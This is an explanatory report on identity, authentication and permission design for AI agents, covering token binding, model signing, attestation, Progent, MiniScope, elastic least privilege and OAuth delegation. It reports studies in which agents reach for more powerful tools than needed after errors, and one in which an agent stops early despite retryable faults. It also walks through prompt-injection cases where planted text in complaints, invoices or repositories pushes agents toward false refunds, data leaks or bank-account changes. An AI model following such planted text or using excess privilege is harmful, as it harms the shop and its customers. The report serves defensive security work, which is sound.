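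*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a different route for agent platforms. The platform gives each agent an identifier that it never reuses for another agent, and signs a grant for the agent. The agent exchanges this grant for access tokens at the service that protects the data. A company has to establish trust in the platform only once, rather than separately for every agent. The proposal is an early individual draft. Carleton works at Anthropic, which runs agents for customers.

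### Tokens that work only with a private key

Once the refund agent has proved its identity, it can obtain an access token for the payment system. OAuth has two common ways to make this token sender-constrained, so that it works only with the agent's private key.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF published as RFC 9449, works at the level of the request. The agent creates a key pair and sends the public key when it asks for a token. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each later request, the agent sends the token and a newly signed proof that contains:

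- the type of request, such as reading or submitting data
- the web address it is for, without any search terms at the end
- the time and a unique number
- a fingerprint of the access token

The payment system checks the token as usual. It then verifies the signature on the proof, confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token, and compares the other details with the request it received. It rejects proofs that are too old, and it can keep a list of recent proofs and reject any it has already seen.

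Mutual TLS, as described in RFC 8705, works at the connection level. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic to secure websites, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the agent also presents one and signs a record of the opening exchange with its private key. The access token contains a fingerprint of the agent's certificate, and the payment system refuses the token if the fingerprint doesn't match the certificate on the connection.

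Both methods stop a thief who has found only the token, perhaps in a log or a configuration file. They also stop a dishonest tool server from collecting an agent's token and using it elsewhere. They do not stop a thief who has also copied the private key. Keeping the key in a security chip makes copying much harder, but an attacker who has misled the agent does not need a copy, because the agent's own software will sign the harmful request.

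Proxies cause different problems for the two methods. Many companies put their services behind a proxy, which ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one. Kasselman and colleagues point out that the agent's connection-level identity then stops at the proxy. A DPoP proof can pass through, but it does not cover the body of the request. An attacker who controls the proxy could therefore change a refund amount in the body from £20 to £2,000 without invalidating the proof.

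To limit this risk for proofs in general, the WIT specification recommends that a proof cover one specific action with its exact details, and last only seconds if possible. One method the IETF is developing for WITs, based on signed web requests, also covers a fingerprint of the body, so the altered refund would fail. The recipient must compare each signed detail with the actual request, or that detail gives no protection.

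The WIT specification also forbids programs from sending a WIT in the part of a request where bearer tokens normally go, because an older service might accept the token there without requiring a proof.

### Tying an identity to particular code and a particular model

The refund agent's certificate may remain valid after somebody changes the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an attacker who replaces the approved model file while the agent keeps its credentials. Checking the user account and program file would not reveal the change. A legitimate upgrade can have a similar effect, which the Kantara group called identity drift.

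Developers can detect such changes with hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. The developer calculates a hash for the agent's code and for each of the model's files, lists the hashes and version numbers in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Applying this method to a model's files is called model signing. Before the agent starts, the system recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

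Under the coalition's approach, an agent that fails this check loses access to high-impact actions, and the system starts to revoke its credentials. This could prevent identity drift during upgrades. A new model has a new hash, so somebody has to approve a new manifest and can review the agent's permissions at the same time. However, every routine update also needs a new manifest. The coalition requires the binding only for agents whose work demands higher assurance.

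An attacker who controls the machine could alter the software that makes this comparison so that it reports the expected hashes. Hardware attestation reduces this risk by running the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates code from the rest of the machine. The environment creates a key pair and produces signed evidence containing the public key and a measurement of the loaded code. An attestation service checks the evidence and issues a short-lived credential for that key. Altered code would produce a different measurement, so it would not receive the credential.

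Attestation evidence tied to a TLS connection stops at a proxy, so it may not reach the service that needs it. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Tirumaleswar Reddy presented a proposal to carry the evidence inside web requests instead. One participant objected that the evidence had to be linked to the session, and mentioned a known vulnerability of this kind. Reddy replied that each request would contain a unique number. Another participant thought combining platform evidence with keys would be very complex, perhaps impossible.

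A valid signature on a model shows who approved the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not whether the approver tested the model well or whether anyone had tampered with the training data. If an attacker planted a hidden behaviour during training, the finished model's signature would still be valid.

These methods also cannot establish how the model will behave in a particular conversation. The refund agent may run the same attested model on Ana's honest complaint and on Carl's complaint, which contains planted instructions, and issue a false refund only for Carl. The shop could add the agent's standing instructions and list of tools to the manifest to detect changes to them, but it cannot add customers' messages, because nobody knows their contents in advance.

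### How an agent checks the services it calls

An agent needs to check the identity of the server it connects to as well as prove its own, or it could leak customers' addresses to a false data store. Ordinary TLS provides the basic check. The server presents a certificate, and the agent's software confirms that a trusted authority issued it for the server address the agent is calling. Mutual TLS includes this check and also has the agent present its own certificate. For connections inside the shop, the software can be stricter and accept only a server with the SPIFFE name of the shop's own payment system.

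The expected name has to come from a reliable source, such as a list that an administrator maintains. If the model takes an address from a web page, TLS will confirm that the agent has reached that address even if it belongs to an attacker, because attackers can get valid certificates for websites they own. A genuine tool server may also return harmful text that somebody else wrote, so authenticating the server does not make its output safe to follow.

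With MCP, the agent software can start a tool server as another program on the same computer. Such a server has no network address and no TLS certificate to check. Before starting it, the software can instead compare the program's hash or signature with an approved version.

For a hosted model, the certificate shows that the agent has reached the provider, but not which model produced the answer. The shop cannot calculate the hash of a model running on the provider's computers, so it must trust the provider to say which model it ran, unless the provider offers attestation evidence.

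Responses can need protection too. An attacker intercepting traffic could attach a genuine signed response, such as "refund approved", to a different request. A draft on signed web requests from the IETF's working group on workload identity addresses this by including a one-time number from the request in the response's signature. But signing the response is optional. At the July meeting, Jonathan Hoyland asked whether an attacker could just remove the signature. Yaron Sheffer, who presented the draft, replied that this depended on how each company configured its system. An agent would have to know in advance to reject unsigned responses.

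Checking a service at another organisation is harder. In SPIFFE, organisations choose their own trust domain names, and no registry prevents two of them from choosing the same one. Before the shop's agent can verify a supplier's service, somebody at the shop has to correctly enter the supplier's trust domain name, the address where it publishes its keys and the method for fetching them. This is manageable for a few long-term suppliers but impractical for agents that find new services while they work.

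### A fine-tuning job from start to finish

Suppose the shop fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further) on September's complaints so that it can sort new ones. The job runs on a build system, a service that runs tasks automatically from a company's stored code. The job needs to read one dataset and save the resulting model in one folder of the shop's model registry.

The simple method is to store a permanent key for the dataset and registry in the build system. A safer method is to use the identity that the build system can already give each job. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) describes how programs on cloud and other platforms use such identities to get credentials for outside services without managing long-lived secrets themselves. The times and names below are invented.

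At 02:00 the build system starts the job and signs an identity token for it. The job sends the token to the shop's credential service, which checks each field.

| Field | Value | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The build system | The signature matches the build system's published key |
| Subject | Code project "complaint-sorter", main branch, task "fine-tune" | All three parts match a rule the administrator wrote |
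| Audience | The shop's credential service | The build system created the token for this service |
| Run number | 812 | The service uses this number to choose the output folder |
| Expiry | 02:05 | The time has not passed |

The identity token gives no access to the data. At 02:01, after the checks succeed, the credential service issues a second credential with permission only to read the dataset complaints/2026-09 and to write to the registry folder complaint-sorter/candidates/run-812. This credential expires at 03:30.

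The job reads the complaints and trains the model until 03:10. It then hashes the model files, signs a manifest and saves everything in its folder. The credential expires at 03:30. If training had taken longer, the job would have needed a new identity token and a second exchange.

The job never had permission to read August's complaints, delete the dataset or replace the shop's current model. A separate job, with its own identity, tests the new model and deploys it. An error in the training code therefore cannot release a faulty model directly to customers.

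A thief can exchange a stolen identity token until 02:05, and can use a stolen second credential to read September's complaints or alter the new model until 03:30. If the second credential is sender-constrained, the thief also needs the job's private key.

The administrator's rule needs as much care as the credentials. If it checks the issuer but not the subject, a stranger could start a job on the same public build service and gain access to the shop's complaints, because the service signs tokens for all its customers. The full rule blocks both the stranger's job and a job from an experimental branch of the shop's own code.

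However, anyone who can change the main branch can make the approved job send the complaints to an outside address. The build system will still issue a genuine token, and every check in the table will pass. The shop therefore needs a second person to review changes to that branch, and should block the job's network access to unknown addresses. The rule is also a standing privilege, because it remains in force after each credential expires.

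### The IETF's unfinished standards

The IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, is trying to standardise how programs name themselves and prove their identity across different platforms. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven working group drafts in June 2026, none of which was yet a finished standard. The minutes of the July meeting record each draft's progress. "Last call" is the final round of comments within the group.

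| Draft | Subject | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workload Identity Practices | How existing platforms provide credentials | Past the working group and under review by an IETF area director |
| Workload Credentials | The WIT and a matching certificate | In last call |
| HTTP signatures | Signed web requests and responses | Chairs planned a last call within weeks |
| Workload Identifier | The format of names | Authors asked for a last call |
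| Architecture | How the parts fit together | Authors asked for a last call |
| Mutual TLS | Proof of identity on a connection | Close to last call |
| Workload Proof Token | A signed proof to accompany a WIT | Little recent progress |

The comments on the credentials draft concerned details, and the hope was to finish it before the group's next meeting, in San Francisco. The practices draft is the furthest along, but it describes what companies already do and leaves out the new WIMSE designs. Companies can use SPIFFE, mutual TLS and DPoP now, while the newer tokens may still change. The SPIFFE project has already adopted the WIT, though it expects support in programming languages to be limited at first.

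The group's main work on AI is the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. It defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model and a set of tools. Each agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE name, and a credential that ties the identifier to a key. The draft combines existing standards and defines no new protocol. By 9 September 2026, WIMSE had adopted it as a working group document under a new name, so the group now controls its text, though adoption does not mean that the members agree with everything in it.

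Several of them had reservations in July. One opposed adopting the draft at that stage because he thought it confused different definitions, and another asked whether it could separate agents from workloads. Pam D. (the name in the minutes) did not believe that all agents are workloads. She asked whether a program with only a client name and a password counts as one.

Her question matters because the draft's methods work best when a platform can supply evidence about a running program. The shop's agent runs on a machine the shop controls, so that machine can supply the evidence. An agent on a customer's laptop has no platform that the shop trusts to attest it. The shop could still give that agent a name and a key, but would know much less about what software was using them.

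Members also disagreed about how much of the problem WIMSE can solve alone. At an IETF (2026) meeting in June, Sheffer said the draft left unclear whether WIMSE was enough or whether agents also needed OAuth for essential steps, such as calling MCP tools. He wanted this settled before last call. Kasselman agreed that the text could be more specific, but wanted to leave room for other authorisation systems because organisations often use several at once.

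## How are an agent's permissions limited to its task?

After the payment system has verified that a request comes from the refund agent, it still has to check what the agent is allowed to do. Under the rule introduced earlier, U ∩ A ∩ T, an agent acting for a person gets only the permissions that the person has (U), the company has approved for the agent (A) and the current task needs (T).

Maya, a support clerk at the shop, asks the agent to refund order 4471.

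| Permission | Maya has it (U) | The agent has it (A) | The task needs it (T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Issue refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email customers | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change delivery addresses | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Export the customer list | No | Yes | No | Refused |

Without T, text planted in a complaint could get the agent to email customers during a refund. Without A, the agent would have all of Maya's permissions, including those for parts of her job that the company never meant to automate. Without U, Maya could ask for the customer list, which she has no right to see, and the agent would act as a confused deputy by fetching it with its own permission.

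The rule can also block legitimate work. If Maya asks the agent to email the new returns policy to every customer, the agent needs the customer list. The intersection includes "email customers" but not "export the customer list", so the agent can't finish. Someone who is allowed to use the list has to approve the export or take over the task.

A plain intersection checks permissions one at a time, but some are dangerous only together, such as reading private records and posting on a public website. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan therefore adds a list of forbidden combinations to a ceiling for each role and a classifier that judges the task.

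Administrators can write down U and A in advance. T is harder, because nobody knows it until Maya types her request.

### Roles, scopes and finer limits

The permission "issue refunds" in the table covers any amount, any order and any card. How well the intersection protects the shop depends on how precisely the system can describe each permission.

Roles are the coarsest common way to limit an agent's permissions. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "support clerk". Roles are easy to manage, but everyone with a role has all its permissions all the time. Microsoft recommends role-based access for agents but warns that a misconfigured permission may do more damage with an agent than with an ordinary service account, because one agent workflow can cross several systems.

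OAuth scopes are usually narrower. A scope is a label in an access token, such as "orders.read", that stands for a kind of action. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), companies now set scopes separately for each tool, and MCP recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more when they need them. But a scope often doesn't specify which object the action applies to.

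*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) considers a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, where developers store code in repositories. With an older type of token carrying the "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs just two read-only tools in that repository. Security researchers have reported an attack in which text planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A newer, fine-grained token with read access to one repository would have prevented this. However, the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write.

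Attribute-based policy decides each request from facts about the requester, the action, the object and the circumstances. The agent's refund request might reach the shop's policy system in this form:

```
requester: refund-agent, acting for Maya (support clerk, on shift)
action:    refund £38 to card ending 9021
object:    order 4471 (total £38, 12 days old, paid by card ending 9021)
time:      14:10
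```

The rule could allow a refund if the employee is on shift, the order is less than 30 days old, the amount does not exceed the order total and the money returns to the card used for the purchase. The facts about the order must come from the shop's own records, because an attacker who misled the agent could use it to supply false ones.

Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396, put similar detail into the request for an OAuth token. The agent's software could ask for a token with these details:

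```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "shop_refund",
    "actions": ["issue"],
    "identifier": "order-4471",
    "max_amount": "50.00",
    "currency": "GBP",
    "destination": "original_card"
  }
]
```

Every entry needs a type, and the type determines which other fields may appear. Here the shop would have to define "shop_refund" and program the payment system to enforce its fields.

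The two methods have different strengths, and a company can use both. The attribute-based system checks the order when the refund request arrives, so it will detect a refund made a minute earlier. The token fixes the order and the maximum amount in advance, so the agent can't switch to another order, but the payment system needs a separate check to catch a second refund.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds a limit on how much data a tool returns to the model. The agent needs the order's total and status but not the customer's phone number. If the order tool leaves the number out, an attacker can't get the agent to leak it.

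### Who writes the policy when the task is a sentence?

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GitLab, a service for managing code, in which a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 saying that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open issue 745 and write in the comment box, and denies it everything else in the user's GitLab session.

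Next, the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The system could erase the agent's context and write a new policy from the new request. This is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the system keeps the context, whatever writes the new policy may read text that an attacker planted in the issue.

A security specialist can write an agent's permission rules by hand. These rules are predictable, but Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue in *MiniScope* that they require expertise and must be written before the task exists, so they often don't fit what the agent is asked to do. A language model can instead write rules for each request as it arrives, but it makes mistakes. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted sensitive or unused ones. Making such a model more cautious would reduce the excess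 permissions but cause it to leave out more of the necessary ones. A third approach calculates the permissions from the tools the agent plans to use.

### Progent lets a model write the rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write permission rules and ordinary software to enforce them. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can limit its arguments, for example by allowing messages only to Alice. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent so that the agent can try another way.

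In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice:

1. The model reads the user's request and writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes a new policy that also allows the agent to read emails and post on Slack.
3. A solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules allows anything another does not, finds that the new policy is broader. Progent asks for approval.
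4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes limiting posts to that name. The solver finds that this only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
5. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this misleads the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver finds another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

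Shi and colleagues can therefore guarantee that the agent's permissions never grow without approval. But the solver can't distinguish a useful expansion from a harmful one. The requests at steps 2 and 5 both came from the text of an email, and the approver has to recognise the difference.

Progent was tested on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB covers ten other scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4o served as the agent and also wrote the policies.

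| Measure | AgentDojo | ASB |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without Progent | 39.9% | 70.3% |
| Attack success with Progent | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Completion of legitimate tasks | About the same | About the same |

In these tests, Progent approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore came from the model writing good policies, not from the guarantee. The first policy alone, written before the model had seen any untrusted text, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero.

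On AgentDojo, a simpler defence that chose a set of tools before the task and ignored their arguments completed fewer tasks and stopped fewer attacks. This supports fine-grained limits, since a rule based only on the tool must either block all email or allow email to anyone.

Approval was rarely necessary, because only 6% of policy updates were expansions. Progent needs additional model calls to write the policy and to judge after each tool call whether to update it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. People who knew which tools to trust could write rules by hand to stop those attacks too.

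### MiniScope calculates the permissions

Zhu and colleagues designed MiniScope to keep language models out of permission decisions altogether. It uses the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already publish, and treats a scope as broader and more sensitive than another if it allows more tools.

The agent submits a plan that lists the tools it intends to call. MiniScope then uses integer programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the least sensitive set of scopes that covers the plan. For a plan that reads and sends mail, it could choose a reading scope and a sending scope instead of one broad scope that also allows deletion. It prompts the user to approve any scope they have not already granted, as a phone does before an app first uses the camera. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks every call against the granted scopes.

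The researchers used a language model to generate requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They measured how close each method came to the smallest set of permissions, how much delay it added and how often it interrupted the user, but did not measure attack success or task completion. When commercial language models chose the permissions, they chose the smallest set in 70–83% of cases, and open models did so in 20–34%. MiniScope's solver also found that six real connectors, which link assistants to services like these, had more permissions than they needed.

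MiniScope added 1–7% to the running time, while the language-model method was far slower and cost an estimated $0.063 more per request. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation at a rate of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. Even at 18%, somebody who uses an agent all day would see a lot of confirmation prompts.

MiniScope's set of permissions is the smallest only by its own measure of sensitivity. For example, one scope might allow reading mail and contacts, and another reading mail and the calendar. Both cover a plan to read mail, but neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope uses a cost model to choose between such scopes but does not discuss whether the answer is unique.

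A larger weakness is that the plan comes from the agent, which MiniScope treats as untrusted. If planted text leads the agent to include deleting mail in its plan, the solver will correctly calculate that the plan needs permission to delete. Only the user can then notice that the task doesn't require deleting anything. Progent's first policy is stronger in this respect, because a model generates it from the user's own words.

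### Agents that choose more power than they need

Even a well-chosen set of permissions may include several ways to do the same job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied which way agents choose. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete it. Three of the tools were standard and three were more powerful, for example because they used administrator access or skipped a safety check. Two language models checked that each tool could complete the task, and human reviewers then removed unclear cases.

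The standard tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns, in which it could retry, switch to another standard tool or use a powerful one. The researchers counted a violation whenever it used a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made this much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but chose one in 13 scenarios after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two.

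General safety training did not reduce unnecessary privilege. After training to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B scored much better on a test of harmful behaviour, but its rate of unnecessary privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically on tool choice worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0% with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

The scenarios exaggerate how often agents would face this choice, because every one included a powerful tool the agent did not need, and most real toolsets are messier. They still show that an agent may use excess permissions just because something went wrong, even without an attacker. An administrator could remove the powerful tools, which is the better remedy if the agent never needs them. This is harder when the agent occasionally needs one.

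### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa designed a system for such agents. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, within limits its owner has set. A separate program, the issuer, grants each extra permission for a limited time and deducts a per-minute charge from the agent's budget, which slowly refills. The agent can see the prices and save budget by returning permissions it no longer needs.

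In their example, the power of a permission, w, is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The price also depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination: untrusted input, private data and a channel to the outside world. If φ is the share of these three properties already present, the multiplier is s = 1/(1 − φ), which gives 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. The issuer refuses the third at any price. Frequent requests add a further factor, h, so the full price is:

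cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

For example, a coding agent may have read public comments, which count as untrusted input, and now need to fix a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, before the charge for repeated requests. If the agent reads first, borrows write access for six of its 20 minutes and then returns it, it uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for the full 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

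The paper also describes an agent that follows planted instructions to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets temporary access to eight private repositories, but its remaining allowance doesn't cover a ninth. When it tries to publish, the issuer refuses permission because the session already includes untrusted input and private data. The issuer would refuse even if the agent had given up its access to the repositories, since the agent may still remember their contents. The same restriction would block a developer with a legitimate reason to move private code into a public repository, unless the owner approved an exception.

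These figures come from a short simulation with illustrative values, and the researchers do not present them as experimental results. The design needs every route to a resource to pass through the issuer. If a tool server has its own permanent key, the agent may be able to use that key's authority without paying for it.

An open question was whether agents would respond to visible prices at all. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this on the same 544 scenarios with eight models. They added a note to each tool's description with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but enforced nothing. For comparison, they tried an instruction to follow least privilege and retry failed tools, and a control in which the notes gave irrelevant response times. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B,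 the model that improved most:

| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Notes and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The price notes alone halved early use of the powerful tools, but in four of the six models where they reduced early use, they mostly delayed the misuse. The agent tried all three standard tools, got an error from each, and then used a powerful one, even though retrying any standard tool would have worked. Visible prices are therefore a poor substitute for enforcement. The experiment did not include the enforced budget, which remains untested.

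### What narrow permissions cost

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used a powerful tool too early in these tests, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks without extra instructions. It usually tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and stopped. Stopping is reasonable when working with a delicate database but frustrating when the fault is temporary, and a company that judged the agent only by its restraint could not tell the two cases apart. Instructing the agent to follow least privilege and retry failed tools raised completion to 32.0%.

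Permissions that are too narrow have a similar effect. The agent stops or asks for more, which invites the careless approvals that NIST warned about. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This makes Progent's zero attack success with a human reviewer look optimistic for everyday use, although many of the requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users approved attacks. Progent's low rate of expansions may help more than the reviewer's skill, because a person who sees few requests has more time for each.

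*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents. Progent has better evidence than MiniScope on attacks and completed tasks, but MiniScope has clearer figures for delay and interruptions. Neither set of tests shows how real users would behave over months.

Narrow permissions also don't stop some attacks. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's coverage attacks that stay within what the task needs, such as a seller tricking a shopping agent into preferring its product. Progent also doesn't control what the agent writes in its answers. MiniScope can't stop additional calls within a scope the user has granted, so an agent allowed to send email for a task that needs one message could send fifty. Both systems would also let Carl's false complaint through.

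### Least agency

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, addresses part of this gap with the principle of least agency. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which introduced the term, advises developers to avoid autonomy that a task doesn't need. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, and least agency also limits how much it decides and does on its own.

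The shop could keep the agent's permission to refund up to £50 but restrict how the agent uses it. If the agent only drafts refunds and Maya sends them, she may notice that Carl has complained four times this month. If the agent issues refunds itself but no more than five an hour, false complaints can cost the shop at most £250 an hour.

Some tasks don't need an agent. The shop's nightly job copies complaints into an archive in the same order every time, so an ordinary program can do it, and text planted in a complaint can't change the program's steps. A language model could still label each complaint without being able to choose any tools. Removing the agent's decisions seems more dependable than adding approvals, since it doesn't rely on a person who may be tired from reading many requests.

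Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, develops a related idea for companies with many agents. He is concerned that a review of each agent's permissions can miss what several agents can do together. One of the shop's agents might summarise complaints in a shared folder, while another reads the folder and approves large refunds. The first has no permission to move money, but planted text that reaches its summary could influence the agent that approves refunds.

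Parisel maps such influence. Two agents can be linked if one writes where the other reads, or if they can communicate directly. He then scores how far apart their permissions lie in the company's structure. Two resources that share only the company score 1/2, and two in the same department score 1/8. Sensitive data or approval powers can double the score. If the highest score for a pair of agents reaches the company's chosen threshold, the map shows a link, and a reviewer counts the second agent's permissions as part of the first agent's possible reach.

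The map will include links that no attacker could use, because Parisel treats any direct communication as possible influence in both directions. He describes the method as a way to find combinations that deserve closer inspection. He illustrates it with an invented company, so the number of false alarms it would raise in a real company is unknown.

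## How is authority passed from a person to an agent, and from one agent to another?

Tom, a clerk in the shop's accounts department, asks an invoice agent to check a bill from a supplier named Harlow Paper. The agent reads the bill and has a second agent look up Harlow's bank account. The second agent, a program Tom has never heard of, sends a request to the supplier database. The database has to check whose authority that agent is using and how much of it Tom passed on.

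### Acting as a person or for a person

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes two ways for a program to use someone else's authority. Suppose an agent uses a database on behalf of a person named Tom. With impersonation, the agent's token names only Tom, so the database cannot tell the agent from him. With delegation, the token names both Tom, whose authority is being used, and the agent using it.

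An impersonation token can be narrow in scope and expire quickly, so it can satisfy both least privilege and least persistence. Its weakness is that the agent's actions are recorded as the person's, as with the borrowed logins that NIST criticised. The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used login standards. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes insurance companies whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

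Impersonation also prevents a company from setting different rules for a person and that person's agent. A sample payment rule from the Coalition for Secure AI allows a payment of up to 5,000 to an approved supplier if the risk score is below 70, the agent has the role "invoice-agent" and the user is an accounts payable analyst. The payment system can apply this rule only if it can identify both the agent and the user. The coalition prefers delegation for anything more complex than a simple tool call.

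### What a token exchange sends and returns

Token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another at an authorisation server. To get a delegation token, the invoice agent sends these fields, along with labels that give the type of each token:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `grant_type` | A fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange |
| `subject_token` | Tom's token |
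| `actor_token` | The agent's own token |
| `resource` or `audience` | The service where the agent will use the new token |
| `scope` | The permissions the agent is asking for |

The server checks both tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token, usually with its lifetime in seconds. The new token's subject field (`sub`) names Tom and its actor field (`act`) names the agent. In the standard's examples, a request without an actor token produces an impersonation token. Even when the agent sends an actor token, the server decides whether the new token names both Tom and the agent.

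Tom's token can also include a `may_act` field, which names the program that may act for him. The server can then refuse any other program that presents the token. Under the standard, each company decides whether programs must authenticate when they ask for an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without authentication, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

### Following one invoice

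The Coalition for Secure AI's main example is an invoice agent, which reads invoices, compares them with purchase orders and proposes payments. When a user signs in, the agent receives a token that identifies both the user and the agent. It may exchange this token for a narrower one for each server it calls. It may also call other agents, for instance to score the risk of fraud. The version here adds a supplier checker and uses invented names and times.

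Invoice 7302 is a request for the shop to pay £1,240 into a bank account. A fraudster could have sent it with a different account number, so the agent has to compare the number with Harlow's record.

1. At 10:00, Tom signs in and gives the invoice agent its task. The authorisation server issues a token for Tom that only this server accepts and that allows the invoice agent to act for him.
2. The invoice agent exchanges Tom's token for one that the document server accepts, and reads invoice 7302.
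3. At 10:02, it exchanges Tom's token again, this time for one that the supplier checker accepts. It sends this token to the supplier checker with its question.
4. The supplier checker exchanges what it received for a token that the supplier database accepts, and presents its own identity as the actor.
5. The database returns the account number on record, and the supplier checker reports whether it matches the invoice.

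| | Tom's token | Token sent to the supplier checker | Token sent to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by | Authorisation server | Supplier checker | Supplier database |
| Subject | Tom | Tom | Tom |
| Actor | None yet | Invoice agent | Supplier checker, and before it the invoice agent |
| Permissions | Read invoices, propose payments, read supplier records | Read supplier record 88 | Read the bank account in supplier record 88 |
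| Expires | 10:30 | 10:07 | 10:04 |

The contents of the last token look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://suppliers.shop.example",
  "sub": "tom",
  "scope": "suppliers.read",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "supplier_record",
      "actions": ["read"],
      "identifier": "88",
      "datatypes": ["bank_account"]
    }
  ],
  "exp": 1791367440,
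  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-checker",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the shop's authorisation server, the audience (`aud`) is the database, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer actor is the program making the request now, and the actor nested inside it acted earlier.

Suppose the invoice contains planted text telling the agent to change Harlow's bank account to the one on the bill. Even if the text misleads both agents, the database refuses the change, because the token only permits reading. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a similar case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and the agent passes a planted payment request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the user never asked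 for a payment.

The narrow token doesn't guarantee that the supplier checker's answer is true. An attacker could trick the checker into reporting a match, and the invoice agent might then propose paying the fraudster, acting under a genuine permission from Tom.

Jones and colleagues require a service to base its decision on the current actor and the token's main fields, and to treat the earlier, nested actors as information only. The database therefore can't refuse a request because an agent it distrusts appeared earlier in the chain. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving or checking the list of actors over several exchanges. They propose six formats, some of which hide part of the chain from the recipient. McGuinness (2026) finds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*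 that there is no consistent way to name actors across different types of token. Both documents are individual drafts, so companies that need a reliable chain today have to agree on their own format.

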